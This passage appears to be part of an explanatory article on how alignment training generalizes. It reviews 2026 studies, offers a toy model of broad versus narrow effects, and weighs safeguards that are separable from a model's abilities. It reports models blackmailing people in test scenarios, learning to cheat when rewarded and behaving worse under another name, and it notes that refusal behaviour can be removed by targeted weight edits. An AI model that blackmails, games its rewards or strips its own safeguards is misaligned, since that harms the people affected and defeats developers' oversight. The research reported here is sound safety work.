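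The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on those dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of questions. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The researchers think the data works because it teaches ethical reasoning, but say they don't fully understand why their methods succeed.

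Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on avoiding harm. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect any of this to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

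These experiments show that training on advice also changes how a model acts, which is useful to a developer. They measured only behavior, not the mechanisms behind it, so they don't show that giving advice and acting well are inseparable.

### Why the results disagree

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action in fictional scenarios. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs choosing the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

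On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the scores came out in the expected order. In most of the more varied chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores, though on one chat test the misaligned documents produced the better-behaved model. When the models were tested as agents, all three had about the same average score.

OpenAI found little effect from about 340 million tokens of documents, while Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. The content differed, and so did the later training, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can end up with different values after identical alignment training if they are first trained on different documents about how a model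 should behave. Such documents may work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later alignment training, which OpenAI's models didn't receive. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an important qualification because it comes from the company that reported the successes. It is compatible with those successes, the best of which came from well-chosen data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data, and some of their obvious first choices also generalized poorly.

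### Spreading too far or not far enough

Training on narrow harmful data can change a model's whole character, while training on good behavior may hardly spread. A simple mathematical model can produce both outcomes. Suppose that behavior in each context depends on a shared part and a part used only in that context:

behavior in context c = a × shared part + specific part for c

The number a says how strongly the shared part affects behavior. Training in k contexts has to raise the behavior by 1 in each of them. If all the parts start at zero, gradient descent with small steps settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes. In a context that was never part of the training, behavior then rises by

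k × a² ÷ (1 + k × a²)

| Strength of the shared part, a | Change elsewhere after training in one context | Change elsewhere after training in ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 1/3 | 10% | 53% |

Narrow harmful training may resemble the top row if the model already has a malicious character that can affect its answers on many subjects. If the model can most easily satisfy the training examples for a good lesson with a habit specific to them, the result may resemble the bottom row. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation shows that the same learning process can produce both broad and narrow effects.

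Contexts count as different only if they differ in the respect that matters. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so a habit specific to chats could satisfy nearly all of it. When Kutasov and colleagues later added descriptions of tools to such chats, the model's test scores improved slightly faster, even though it never needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior apparently depended on the name.

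Training examples in which behavior should stay the same limit how far a change spreads. If a is 1, and training requires a change of 1 in one context and no change in eight others, behavior in an untrained context changes by only 10% as much as in the first. Developers who want a broad change should therefore teach it in varied contexts, and those who want a narrow change should include many contexts in which the model should behave as before.

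Developers may not know everything that their training examples teach. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that got confused about dates and blackmailed people in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the model that had written its training answers. Having a different model answer certain small sets of prompts removed the traits, but dropping those prompts did not, apparently because the remaining examples still passed the traits on. Engels and Nanda could not identify what in the data was responsible.

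### Safeguards that are easier to remove

Separability also has a drawback, because someone can remove a safeguard that is separate from a model's abilities and still have a fully capable model. If the safeguard were entangled with useful skills, removing it would damage those skills too. Research from 2024 found that language models' refusal of harmful requests depended on a small share of their weights. An attacker could remove caution with the same kind of targeted edit that a developer would use to remove flattery. Later training for some other purpose could also weaken a separate safeguard by accident, and tests of ability would not reveal the loss.

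The reply is that a separate safeguard is easier to inspect and repair. Developers who know which part produces refusals can check that part after each round of training and restore it if it has changed. Entanglement would make a mistaken safeguard as hard to change as a good one. With a separate safeguard, developers can correct a model that refuses too many harmless requests without making it less capable.

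While a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, only the company can change them, so easy repair probably matters more than resistance to tampering, unless someone steals the weights. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can edit a copy, and the company can't repair those copies. Removing a dangerous capability before release then protects better than a separable refusal mechanism, if the capability is hard to relearn.
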